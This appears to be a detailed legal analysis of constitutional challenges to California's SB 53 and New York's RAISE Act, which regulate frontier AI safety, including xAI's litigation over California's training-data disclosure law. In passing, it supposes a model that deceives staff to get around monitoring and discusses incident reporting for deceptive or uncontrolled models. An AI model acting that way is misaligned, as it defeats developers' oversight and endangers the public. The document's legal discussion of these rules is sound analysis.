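Bullock thinks a Commerce Clause challenge to the frontier safety laws would probably fail. He reads *Ross* as mostly limiting the doctrine to purposeful discrimination, which even supporters of the argument rarely allege. He adds that the Court in *Pike* pointed out that it was not dealing with a safety law. He regards the investors' claim that the RAISE Act will not make anyone safer as a policy judgment on which New York's legislators reached the opposite conclusion.

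The states can also argue that they regulate only what companies offer to their own residents. Ropes & Gray notes that courts have accepted this defense of state rules on internet content, even when the rules had practical effects outside the state. The firm suggests that the defense may work better for AI, because companies may be able to block access to a model by location more easily than access to a website. Mezzina describes a dispute over a California law on captions for online videos. CNN objected that the law interfered with interstate commerce, and California answered that CNN could detect viewers in the state and show captions only to them.

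An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions the assumption that state AI laws are constitutionally suspect just because they differ. States have different rules on many products sold nationwide, and the dormant Commerce Clause does not require those rules to match.

I find the point about training one model for the whole country much stronger against Colorado than against California or New York.

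If one state requires a change in how a model behaves, the developer may have to change the model everywhere. A requirement to publish a document does not affect the model, and the document costs the same to write however many states require it. The duty to follow a safety framework does affect models, but the developer chooses the safeguards itself.

### Does either law favor local companies?

SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state developers. It applies the same thresholds to every developer and has no exemption for Californians. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds no discrimination in any of the significant state AI laws it considers. If anything, California has put most of the burden on its own companies. xAI's complaint lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the major developers, and all four are headquartered in California. According to a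 California State Assembly committee analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. SB 53 is therefore a poor example of the laws that worry judges most, which are those that burden outsiders with no vote in the state.

The RAISE Act has one clause that treats out-of-state institutions worse than those in New York. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act does not apply to academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", or to the state's Empire AI consortium. A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model and ran it partly in New York would not be exempt. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have all the duties of a large frontier developer.

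That university would have a good discrimination claim, but no university is known to have trained a model above the threshold. A commercial developer would have trouble making the same claim. The Supreme Court said in *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997) that discrimination means treating similar businesses differently, and a company selling AI services does different work from a college research lab. Even a successful claim might achieve little, because a court could extend the exemption to all universities or strike it out, and either remedy would leave every commercial developer's duties in place.

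### How far does each law reach?

SB 53 is more vulnerable to this argument because it has no territorial clause. Its definition of a frontier developer mentions no place, and "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party anywhere. Read literally, the act would cover a company that trained a model in Texas and offered it only to Texans. The law in *Ross* applied to farmers only if they sold pork in California, so they could avoid it by leaving that market. SB 53's wording gives developers no such option.

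A court can avoid the problem by reading a territorial limit into the act. California courts presume that the legislature does not intend its statutes to apply to conduct outside the state unless it clearly says so. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers in the a16z interview, expects that courts might interpret such laws as covering only products used, sold or deployed within the state. That would prevent SB 53 from being struck down on this ground, but companies would not know how much connection with California makes the law apply to them.

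A successful challenge might strike down only part of a law, as happened with California's royalty on art resales. The state had required sellers of fine art who lived there to pay artists a royalty, even when the sale took place elsewhere. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state could not regulate those outside sales, and it struck only that part of the law. *Ross* came later and may have weakened the decision. A similar ruling on SB 53 would protect only developers or activities with no real link to California.

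New York avoided much of the interstate commerce problem by limiting the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit could help the act survive a Commerce Clause challenge. It should help, because a developer can avoid the act entirely by keeping its model out of New York.

However, the clause limits which models the act covers, but not where the regulated conduct takes place. Once a model is in use in New York, the developer must report a serious incident even if it occurs in a Texas data center and involves only Texas staff. The state can reply that the same model serves New Yorkers, so a failure in Texas is a warning about a risk to them too.

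Open-weight models are the harder case because a developer might forbid New Yorkers to use its model, and someone in Buffalo could still download it. The model would then be "operating" partly in New York, and the clause doesn't require the developer to be the one operating it. A court could read the clause more narrowly. A developer that had really tried to stay out of New York would also have a stronger claim than one that sells subscriptions there.

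New York's registration rule raises a separate concern. William Jay, the third lawyer in the a16z interview, objected to laws that bar a company from marketing a model until it has filed papers with the state. He conceded that the burden might be small but thought a company should not need one state's permission to do business in the national market. The amended RAISE Act is less vulnerable to this objection because an unregistered developer can still release its model outside New York. The act also differs from the law in the bus case that Cato relies on. That law let Washington State refuse a license because it thought another bus was unnecessary, while the RAISE Act does not let New York's office reject a complete filing because it dislikes the model.

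### A developer in Texas

An imaginary company in Austin has $2 billion in annual revenue, trains its models in Texas and sells access to them in every state. In March 2027, with both laws in force, it releases a new frontier model. Texas has its own AI law, which among other things bans building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but Texas has no counterpart to the duties in the California and New York laws.

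| What the company must do | California | New York | Extra work for the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | Little, if it writes one framework to New York's standard |
| Publish a transparency report | By the day of release | The same | None: one report works for both |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | A second filing of the same summary |
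| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | A second filing and a much earlier deadline |
| Register and pay a fee | Not required | Required | New York only |
| Run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | Required | Not required | California only |

The two public documents overlap almost completely. The transparency report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer also includes summaries of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check whether their existing governance documents can meet New York's requirements.

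Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company determines that its model has deceived staff to get around monitoring, seriously enough to count as an incident. New York's report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California's is due within 15 days of the discovery. Both states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use; Counsel Stack reproduces California's list. The company can therefore send one description to both states on Thursday and correct it later if it learns more. New York's deadline leaves the company less time to investigate and may take a few people away from dealing with the incident.

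Registration is New York's most distinctive duty. The company must name three contacts and list every New York office. If it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners with 50% or more. Companies must refile if this information changes, and the state publishes a list of those that have registered, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The fee is harder to predict because it depends on the office's costs and how the department divides them.

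California's whistleblower rules might have little effect on an Austin company with no employees in California. The company could argue that California has no authority to regulate relations between a Texas employer and its Texas staff. SB 53's wording doesn't settle the question.

### How a court would weigh the cost

No estimate of what either law costs a developer appears to have been published. Ramaswamy and Perault say that judges almost never have the figures that *Pike* requires, and they ask whether a burden becomes "clearly excessive" at $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit, or at $3 or $4. The lack of data hurts the challenger most, because the challenger has to prove the burden.

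If New York's separate requirements cost the Austin company a hypothetical $1 million a year, that would be 0.05% of its revenue, or about 0.2% for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The farmers in the pork case lost even though they alleged that costs would rise by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million across the industry.

The laws' costs have to be weighed against a small chance of a very large loss. Spending $1 million a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss to New Yorkers by 0.1 percentage points. If ten companies each spent that much, the total reduction would have to be one percentage point, which is a large effect to expect from paperwork requirements. Nobody has measured the actual effect, and a judge would be unlikely to decide the case on such a calculation.

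A court would more likely ask whether the safety benefit is believable. Perault and Ramaswamy argue it is not, because a malicious developer could file every document and still release something dangerous. They also think assessing catastrophic risks could distract small developers from more routine safety problems. These are reasonable criticisms of the policy, but the states have a better record to rely on than Colorado did. New York's legislature found that leading developers already publish safety frameworks, that not all provide consistent and sufficient information, and that prompt reports would help officials spot emerging threats. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite legislative hearings and an expert report on frontier AI.

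Both sides can use New York's finding about voluntary frameworks. If companies already write these documents, the law costs them little but also adds less safety. The state's best answer is that a company can drop a voluntary promise when competition gets tougher, but may face a penalty if it breaks a framework published under the RAISE Act.

Under *Pike*, a court also considers whether a state could get the same benefit with less effect on interstate commerce. New York could have accepted a copy of California's incident report on California's 15-day schedule. But 15 days is a long time to wait if a model is out of control, and the Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. New York's shorter deadline looks like an ordinary choice about speed, which courts usually leave to legislatures.

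Conflicting state requirements would be a more serious problem. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck could not legally cross both states without changing its equipment, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* left open how courts should treat conflicting state requirements today. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not conflict in this way, because a company that meets the stricter rule on each point satisfies both.

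### The strongest claim and the facts it needs

The best Commerce Clause claim is that California cannot apply SB 53 to a developer with no meaningful connection to the state. This claim relies on the part of the doctrine that *Ross* left intact and on the act's literal wording. It would not require a judge to compare compliance costs with the value of preventing a catastrophe.

It is hard to find a company that can make the interstate commerce argument. A developer with its headquarters in Palo Alto or San Francisco plainly cannot, and one that sells to Californians would have only a slightly better case. The ideal challenger would be a company that had no offices, staff, servers or customers in California but had still received a letter from the state's attorney general demanding its safety framework. A company that used a powerful model only internally, in another state, might come close.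 Against New York, the nearest equivalent would be an open-weight developer that had blocked New York users but received a demand because someone there had downloaded its model.

The *Pike* claim is weaker now but could get stronger as more states legislate. A challenger would want records of staff hours and legal fees for each state, evidence that a state filing had delayed a national release, and proof that officials learned nothing new from a second report. It would help the challenger most if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep confidential, or if New York's new office wrote reporting rules that no single national process could satisfy. Ramaswamy and Perault want the White House's regulatory review office to analyze the costs and benefits of contested state laws, and the federal government to present the results to judges. The Commerce review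 could have started that work.

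## The compelled speech argument against the two laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosures, so the First Amendment is a more natural basis for a challenge than the Commerce Clause. A challenger can also cite recent First Amendment decisions. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that two of California's climate disclosure rules probably violate the First Amendment. Nine days later it heard xAI's challenge to a California law on AI training data. Both cases bear on which test a court would apply to SB 53, though neither involves that law.

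The requirements to disclose dates, contact details and accounts of incidents look fairly safe in both states. The public summaries of catastrophic risk are the most vulnerable to challenge, and the climate ruling has made them harder to defend in California.

### Three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment gives companies as well as people a right to stay silent, and that right covers plain facts as well as opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of scrutiny for laws that compel disclosure:

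| Level | When a court applies it | What the state must show | How laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | They rarely survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The speech is commercial | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Results vary |
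| *Zauderer* | The speech is commercial, and the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | Most survive |

Advertising is the standard example of commercial speech. The Supreme Court protects such speech less than political speech because its main value is the information it gives customers. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned New York's ban on an electric utility's advertisements promoting electricity use. The Court agreed that the state had a substantial interest in saving energy, but it struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for products that would not raise energy use.

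In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding that kind of fact.

Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, also apply it to factual disclosures that have nothing to do with deception, such as health information. xAI wants courts to adopt the narrower view that it covers only misleading advertising, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe as a minority position.

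In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited when the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to include a disclaimer in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages, which the Court found unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

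### How the Ninth Circuit separates facts from opinions

Ninth Circuit panels have since upheld some disclosure laws and blocked others. In 2019 a panel upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made retailers warn customers that carrying a cell phone in a pocket could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the panel said the ordinance did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels, however, blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was in dispute.

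Two rulings from 2024 matter more for SB 53 because they concern companies' reports about their own practices rather than warnings written by the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the state how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A lower court had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. Judge Smith (2024) wrote the opinion reversing that decision.

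The panel thought a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might well be commercial speech. But the reports also had to reveal the company's opinions on contested categories that the state had chosen. One example, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, is whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation. The panel held that California could not compel such speech without satisfying strict scrutiny.

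In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a technology trade group challenged a law that required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The Ninth Circuit held that requiring businesses to "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful content did not regulate commercial speech, and it blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the panel answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government sees the speech.

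A 2025 decision, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, is much better for the states. Oregon makes drug manufacturers explain certain price increases to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit treated these explanations as commercial speech because they gave economic information about specific products on the market. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, even though the companies had to give their reasons as well as their prices.

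### The climate disclosure ruling

California's climate laws, which Newsom signed in 2023, require disclosures of both kinds. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

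The Ninth Circuit's decision split the two laws into parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026):

- **Emissions from a company's own sources and the energy it buys** (Scopes 1 and 2): California may require these reports.
- **Emissions elsewhere in its supply chain and from customers' use of its products** (Scope 3): the requirement probably violates the First Amendment.
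- **Climate-related financial risk** (SB 261): the requirement probably violates the First Amendment.

According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the decision left in place the next day's deadline for the first emissions reports. The Chamber called the result a victory, while Attorney General Bonta's office and the Environmental Defense Fund defended the laws, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

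FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) describes how the judges pressed the lawyers in January on where standardized data ends and narrative based on judgment begins. The result fits that distinction. The Scope 3 part also suggests that even a numerical disclosure can fail, perhaps because a company has to estimate emissions that it neither causes directly nor controls.

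SB 261 closely resembles SB 53. Both require large companies to publish a document about a serious and uncertain risk and what they are doing to reduce it. California can still distinguish the two laws by their subject, because a climate risk report concerns the finances of a whole company, which could be a supermarket chain, whereas SB 53 covers the models a developer builds. SB 261 also requires companies to follow an outside reporting framework, while SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and thresholds. These differences are real, and California now needs them to defend SB 53, because the decision binds federal trial courts in the state unless a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court overturns it.

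### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The case that AI companies have watched most closely concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary to cover, including the datasets' owners and size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53.

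xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January and made three constitutional claims in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

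xAI's longest argument relied on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has said that trade secrets can count as property. xAI wrote that rivals who learned its data sources would immediately get the same data, making its secrets worthless. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, saw one point in the company's favor. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, so it applies to information that developers gathered before they could know about the law. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, which made it hard to argue that compliance must reveal secrets.

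xAI also called the law too vague to follow, because it doesn't define "dataset" or explain how high-level a summary may be.

The company argued that AB 2013 dictates what developers say and favors one viewpoint, so a court should apply strict scrutiny. It cited a legislative analysis suggesting that the disclosures would help "identify and mitigate biases". It also argued that the law would fail any level of scrutiny because customers care how well a model performs, not what data it learned from, and only competitors could use the details.

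In a footnote to the motion, xAI told the court that it had posted a limited disclosure as a precaution, citing its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety document that it calls a "frontier AI framework". xAI therefore had a document of that name online two days before SB 53 took effect, and it has not asked a court to excuse it from publishing one.

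### Judge Bernal's decision

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had standing but had not shown that any of its three claims was likely to succeed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from his order.

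Bernal first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because, although they are not advertisements, they give people information that helps them choose between AI models. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and was not in the statute. He wrote that a customer might simply want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

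He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether later evidence would show that the summaries were of little use, or that California had demanded more than it needed.

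xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. The California Department of Justice said it "celebrates this key win," according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

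California kept its law in force, but the order is less helpful to SB 53 than the result suggests. Bernal applied the more demanding of the two commercial speech tests to a law that mostly requires factual disclosures. A judge who followed his approach would review SB 53's risk summaries at least as strictly.

### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March, in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief of 15 May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported.

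The company had already set out its theory to the Supreme Court, where drug makers are challenging the *Stolfi* decision. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction. It reasons that a company that would rather say nothing is not advertising, so a law that makes it speak should face strict scrutiny. xAI considers the Ninth Circuit's wider definition circular because almost any fact about a product could interest some customer, so a state could compel almost any disclosure. It gives the hypothetical examples of states making Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs report how many hours its junior bankers work.

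Some of xAI's examples are much closer to SB 53. xAI lists a company's internal analysis of a product's flaws among the things the company may keep private even if customers want to know them. A summary of a catastrophic risk assessment is that kind of analysis. In a footnote, however, xAI concedes that health and safety warnings may fall under *Zauderer* because of their long history. California could use that concession, although a safety framework is much longer and more open-ended than a warning label.

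California filed its answer on 15 July. Bonta described the summaries as "classic commercial speech" that helps people decide which model to use, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that transparency about training data was an important governmental interest, Law360 reported.

A week later, several groups filed briefs supporting the state. The most detailed reply to xAI's arguments came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups. Its lawyers compare the summaries to ingredient labels and note that xAI made the same comparison in court when defending its trade secrets. xAI had argued that it has no economic motive to make the disclosures. The lawyers answer that a food company has no motive to reveal saturated fat either, and that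 disclosure laws exist to overcome such reluctance.

They also accuse xAI of quoting selectively. The Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" as a proposal to do business, and xAI left out "usually". That is a fair criticism of xAI's claim that the definition is fixed, but a court would still have to decide how far beyond advertising commercial speech extends.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes another brief, which asks for a relaxed standard wherever a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best way to keep a model from helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done so unless they know something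 about the data.

The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and none appears to have followed by early December.

### Which duties ask for facts?

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly follow this advice.

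| What the company must provide | Who receives it | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages, types of output and restrictions on use | The public | Fact |
| The role of outside evaluators | The public | Fact |
| Safety procedures, such as how the company protects model weights | The public | Fact, once the company has adopted them |
| Thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous | The public | Judgment |
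| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public | Judgment |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The state | Judgment |
| The date and description of an incident | The state | Fact |
| The reasons an event counts as an incident | The state | Mostly fact, with some judgment about deception and risk |
| Contacts and major owners (New York only) | The state | Fact |

The requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report should satisfy *Zauderer* in any court that applies it beyond misleading advertising. These facts describe a product, and most would appear in ordinary marketing. A challenger would have a stronger case against the other public documents.

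### Safety frameworks

SB 53 requires a large AI company to publish a document explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, under ten headings chosen by the legislature, even if the company's head thinks such risk is science fiction. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies speak in state-chosen categories, and in *NetChoice* it objected to making them give opinions about a risk and then reduce it. SB 53 includes both requirements. A challenger could add that developers reduce some risks by limiting what a model may say, so the law pushes them to restrict speech much as the children's law in *NetChoice* did.

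California's best answer is that a framework records the company's own policy. In *X Corp.*, the panel distinguished existing policies from opinions about them and suggested that a state could require disclosure of the policies. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to describe a model as dangerous. The skeptical company could write that it considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely and set its thresholds accordingly. The law is therefore very different from the glyphosate warning, which required companies to put the state's disputed conclusion on their own products.

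Catastrophic AI risk is also less politically charged than hate speech. People disagree about how likely AI is to help someone make a biological weapon, but hardly anyone would find that acceptable. The harms in *NetChoice* came from content that children might read or watch, whereas SB 53 deals with deaths, cyberattacks and models that escape control.

A harder problem for the state is showing that a framework is commercial speech at all. AB 2013's summaries resemble a product label, so Bernal's conclusion was fairly natural. A framework covers how the whole company is run, and its main readers are officials, researchers and the general public. Some customers might read it too, such as a bank that wants to know how a developer protects its model from theft. But when California stresses public safety, it makes the framework look less like information for customers.

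If the state gets past that question, its position improves, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than helping people compare products, and much stronger than the "consumer curiosity" that courts have found insufficient. The state would still have to show that publishing the framework helps prevent those deaths. It could argue that outside experts can spot weak safeguards, and that a company is less likely to abandon a public promise.

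Under strict scrutiny, the challenger would probably win. A judge would ask why the developer couldn't send its framework to the state in confidence, which would let officials check it without compelling public speech. Even then, the court might strike down only the duty to publish. The duties to write a framework and follow it could remain in force because they regulate how a company manages danger, but the public could no longer see whether the company followed its framework.

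SB 53's light regulation is a disadvantage in a compelled speech challenge. A law that required developers to secure their model weights in specific ways would cost them more, but it would raise much less of a speech problem because it would regulate conduct.

### Risk assessments

Of the disclosures either law requires, the risk summaries in transparency reports are the most vulnerable to a compelled speech challenge. In a typical summary, a company might write that its model gives a novice some help with a biological weapon but that, with safeguards, the remaining risk is acceptable. That is an expert opinion about an uncertain future, and other experts may disagree. Sokhansanj and Arnold also note that courts seem warier of disclosures that suggest a company's product is harmful, as a frank summary could.

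The climate ruling helps a challenger most on this point, since SB 261 also required companies to publish their views of a risk. California would have to rely on *Stolfi*, in which the court treated drug companies' explanations of their own decisions as commercial speech. The state could argue that a developer's account of why it thought a model was safe enough to release is the same kind of explanation and concerns a product on sale. It could add that an assessment contains many facts, such as which tests the developer ran and how the model scored. If a court upheld the requirement only for the factual parts, developers might still have to publish test results but not the conclusions they drew from them.

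The summaries of risk from internal use should be easier to defend because they go only to the state, so they reveal nothing to competitors and don't change what the company tells the public. But under *NetChoice*, confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem. These summaries also concern models that employees use inside the company, sometimes before anyone can buy them, so there may be no customer or transaction to make the speech commercial. A judge who took the Ninth Circuit's categories literally could apply strict scrutiny.

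California would still have a reasonable defense, because it needs the information and could hardly get it in a way that burdens speech less. Outsiders can't observe a model that a company uses only in-house.

### Incident reports and registration

Governments have long required businesses to report accidents, and courts rarely treat this as a free speech issue. Employers report serious workplace injuries, drug companies report side effects, and banks report cyberattacks. An AI incident report contains similar information, including what happened, when, and why it qualifies as a reportable incident. A company would have a hard time persuading a judge that the Constitution protects its right not to report a theft of model weights that led to a death.

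The challenger's strongest case is against the duty to report incidents in which a model deceives its own developer. The company must decide whether the model's behavior was deception and whether it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Researchers could reasonably disagree on both points, and a company might object to making what amounts to an admission about its product. The state can answer that the company needs to report only what it has concluded, or in New York what it has good reason to believe. The state can add that the company is free to explain its doubts in the report.

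A challenger might compare New York's registration rule to a license to speak. But courts worry most about licenses that officials can refuse because they dislike the speaker, and New York's office cannot refuse registration for that reason.

### The ban on false statements

This duty restricts speech instead of compelling it, so *Zauderer* does not apply. Under *Central Hudson*, the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. The state could therefore punish a developer that falsely told business customers it had tested a model for weapons risks.

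The argument is stronger when a company speaks outside the marketplace. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals and held that a statement doesn't lose all protection just because it is false. If a chief executive writes in a newspaper that fears of AI disaster are exaggerated, he or she is taking part in a public debate, and a penalty for "misleading" readers would be risky for the state to defend.

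The good-faith exception in both laws reduces that danger. A court could also leave the ban in place for factual claims about tests, safeguards and compliance, but refuse to apply it to opinions about the future of AI.

### What a ruling for xAI would do to SB 53

xAI could win on grounds that barely affect SB 53. If the Ninth Circuit decided that AB 2013 takes trade secrets without payment, California could point out that SB 53 lets companies redact theirs, a provision that Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve. A ruling that "high-level summary" is too vague would have even less effect, because SB 53 does not use the phrase.

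A narrow ruling on speech would do somewhat more damage. The court could accept that the summaries are commercial speech but find that they give customers too little information to justify the intrusion. Companies would then ask for evidence that SB 53's documents do any good. Without measurements of the documents' effects, California would have to rely on expert testimony and the findings in the statute.

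A broad ruling would adopt xAI's definition of commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny to nearly every other disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that such a ruling could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. In the article, two people working to defend AB 2013 say they expect California to win, and one calls xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

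Their optimism that the court will not rule broadly seems justified for now, because a three-judge panel generally cannot overrule earlier Ninth Circuit decisions such as *Stolfi* or the Berkeley case. It can only distinguish them, for instance because Oregon's drug makers report to an agency while AI developers must publish on their own websites. That distinction would threaten SB 53's public reports but not its confidential ones.

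The bigger threat is the drug makers' case at the Supreme Court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). The docket shows that xAI filed its brief there on 26 March. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The Solicitor General's office, which has members on the task force, normally writes the answer. The administration could therefore use the case to argue for stricter limits on state disclosure laws without suing California or New York over AI.

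A win for California would not necessarily protect SB 53 either. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 under *Zauderer* as a law about factual product information, SB 53's requirement to publish basic facts in transparency reports would be safer. But if the opinion emphasized how little judgment AB 2013 requires, challengers could cite it against SB 53's risk summaries. The court could also add little new law by agreeing with Bernal that xAI has not yet produced enough evidence.

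### Why New York's law faces different precedent

A company would almost certainly have to challenge the RAISE Act in a federal court in New York, where courts follow the Second Circuit. They may consider the Ninth Circuit's decisions but do not have to follow them, so neither the climate ruling nor a victory for xAI would bind them. A Supreme Court decision would bind courts in both circuits.

The Second Circuit has been fairly willing to uphold laws that require factual disclosures. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury, even though the law was meant to protect the environment rather than correct misleading advertising. It later upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants must show calorie counts on their menus. xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* would therefore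 contradict Second Circuit precedent too.

A challenger can also use precedents from the same court. In 1996 it blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest. New York can easily distinguish that case, since the RAISE Act aims to prevent mass casualties. But a mercury label and a calorie count are much simpler than a safety framework, and the court did not decide in either of those cases how to treat a company's opinion about a disputed risk.

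A more recent case, *Volokh v. James* (2025), involved a New York law about hateful posts on social media. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite it for the point that requiring a company to state the terms on which it provides its service does not force it into a controversy. That point would help New York defend the parts of a framework that describe existing procedures. It would help less with the risk summaries, or with the requirement to describe "in detail" how the company handles each of the ten topics. That requirement may make a company reveal more of its reasoning than SB 53 does.

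New York's new office could change the analysis by writing its own reporting rules. If it asked for dates, test scores and descriptions of events, it would strengthen the state's position. A rule that made developers rate their models on a state-designed scale of danger would look much more like the reports in *X Corp.*

The two courts could also reach opposite results. A victory over SB 53 might then help a developer little, because people in California could still read the framework it publishes to comply with the RAISE Act. To keep its risk assessments private, the developer would also have to defeat the publication rules in New York and Illinois, or win at the Supreme Court.

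## Bills in Congress that would override state AI laws

Congress could displace both SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single statute. A lawsuit usually challenges one state's law at a time, and a funding condition works only if the state accepts it. If the statute had an express preemption clause, a judge would only have to decide which state duties the clause covers, because nobody seriously doubts that Congress can regulate a nationwide AI industry.

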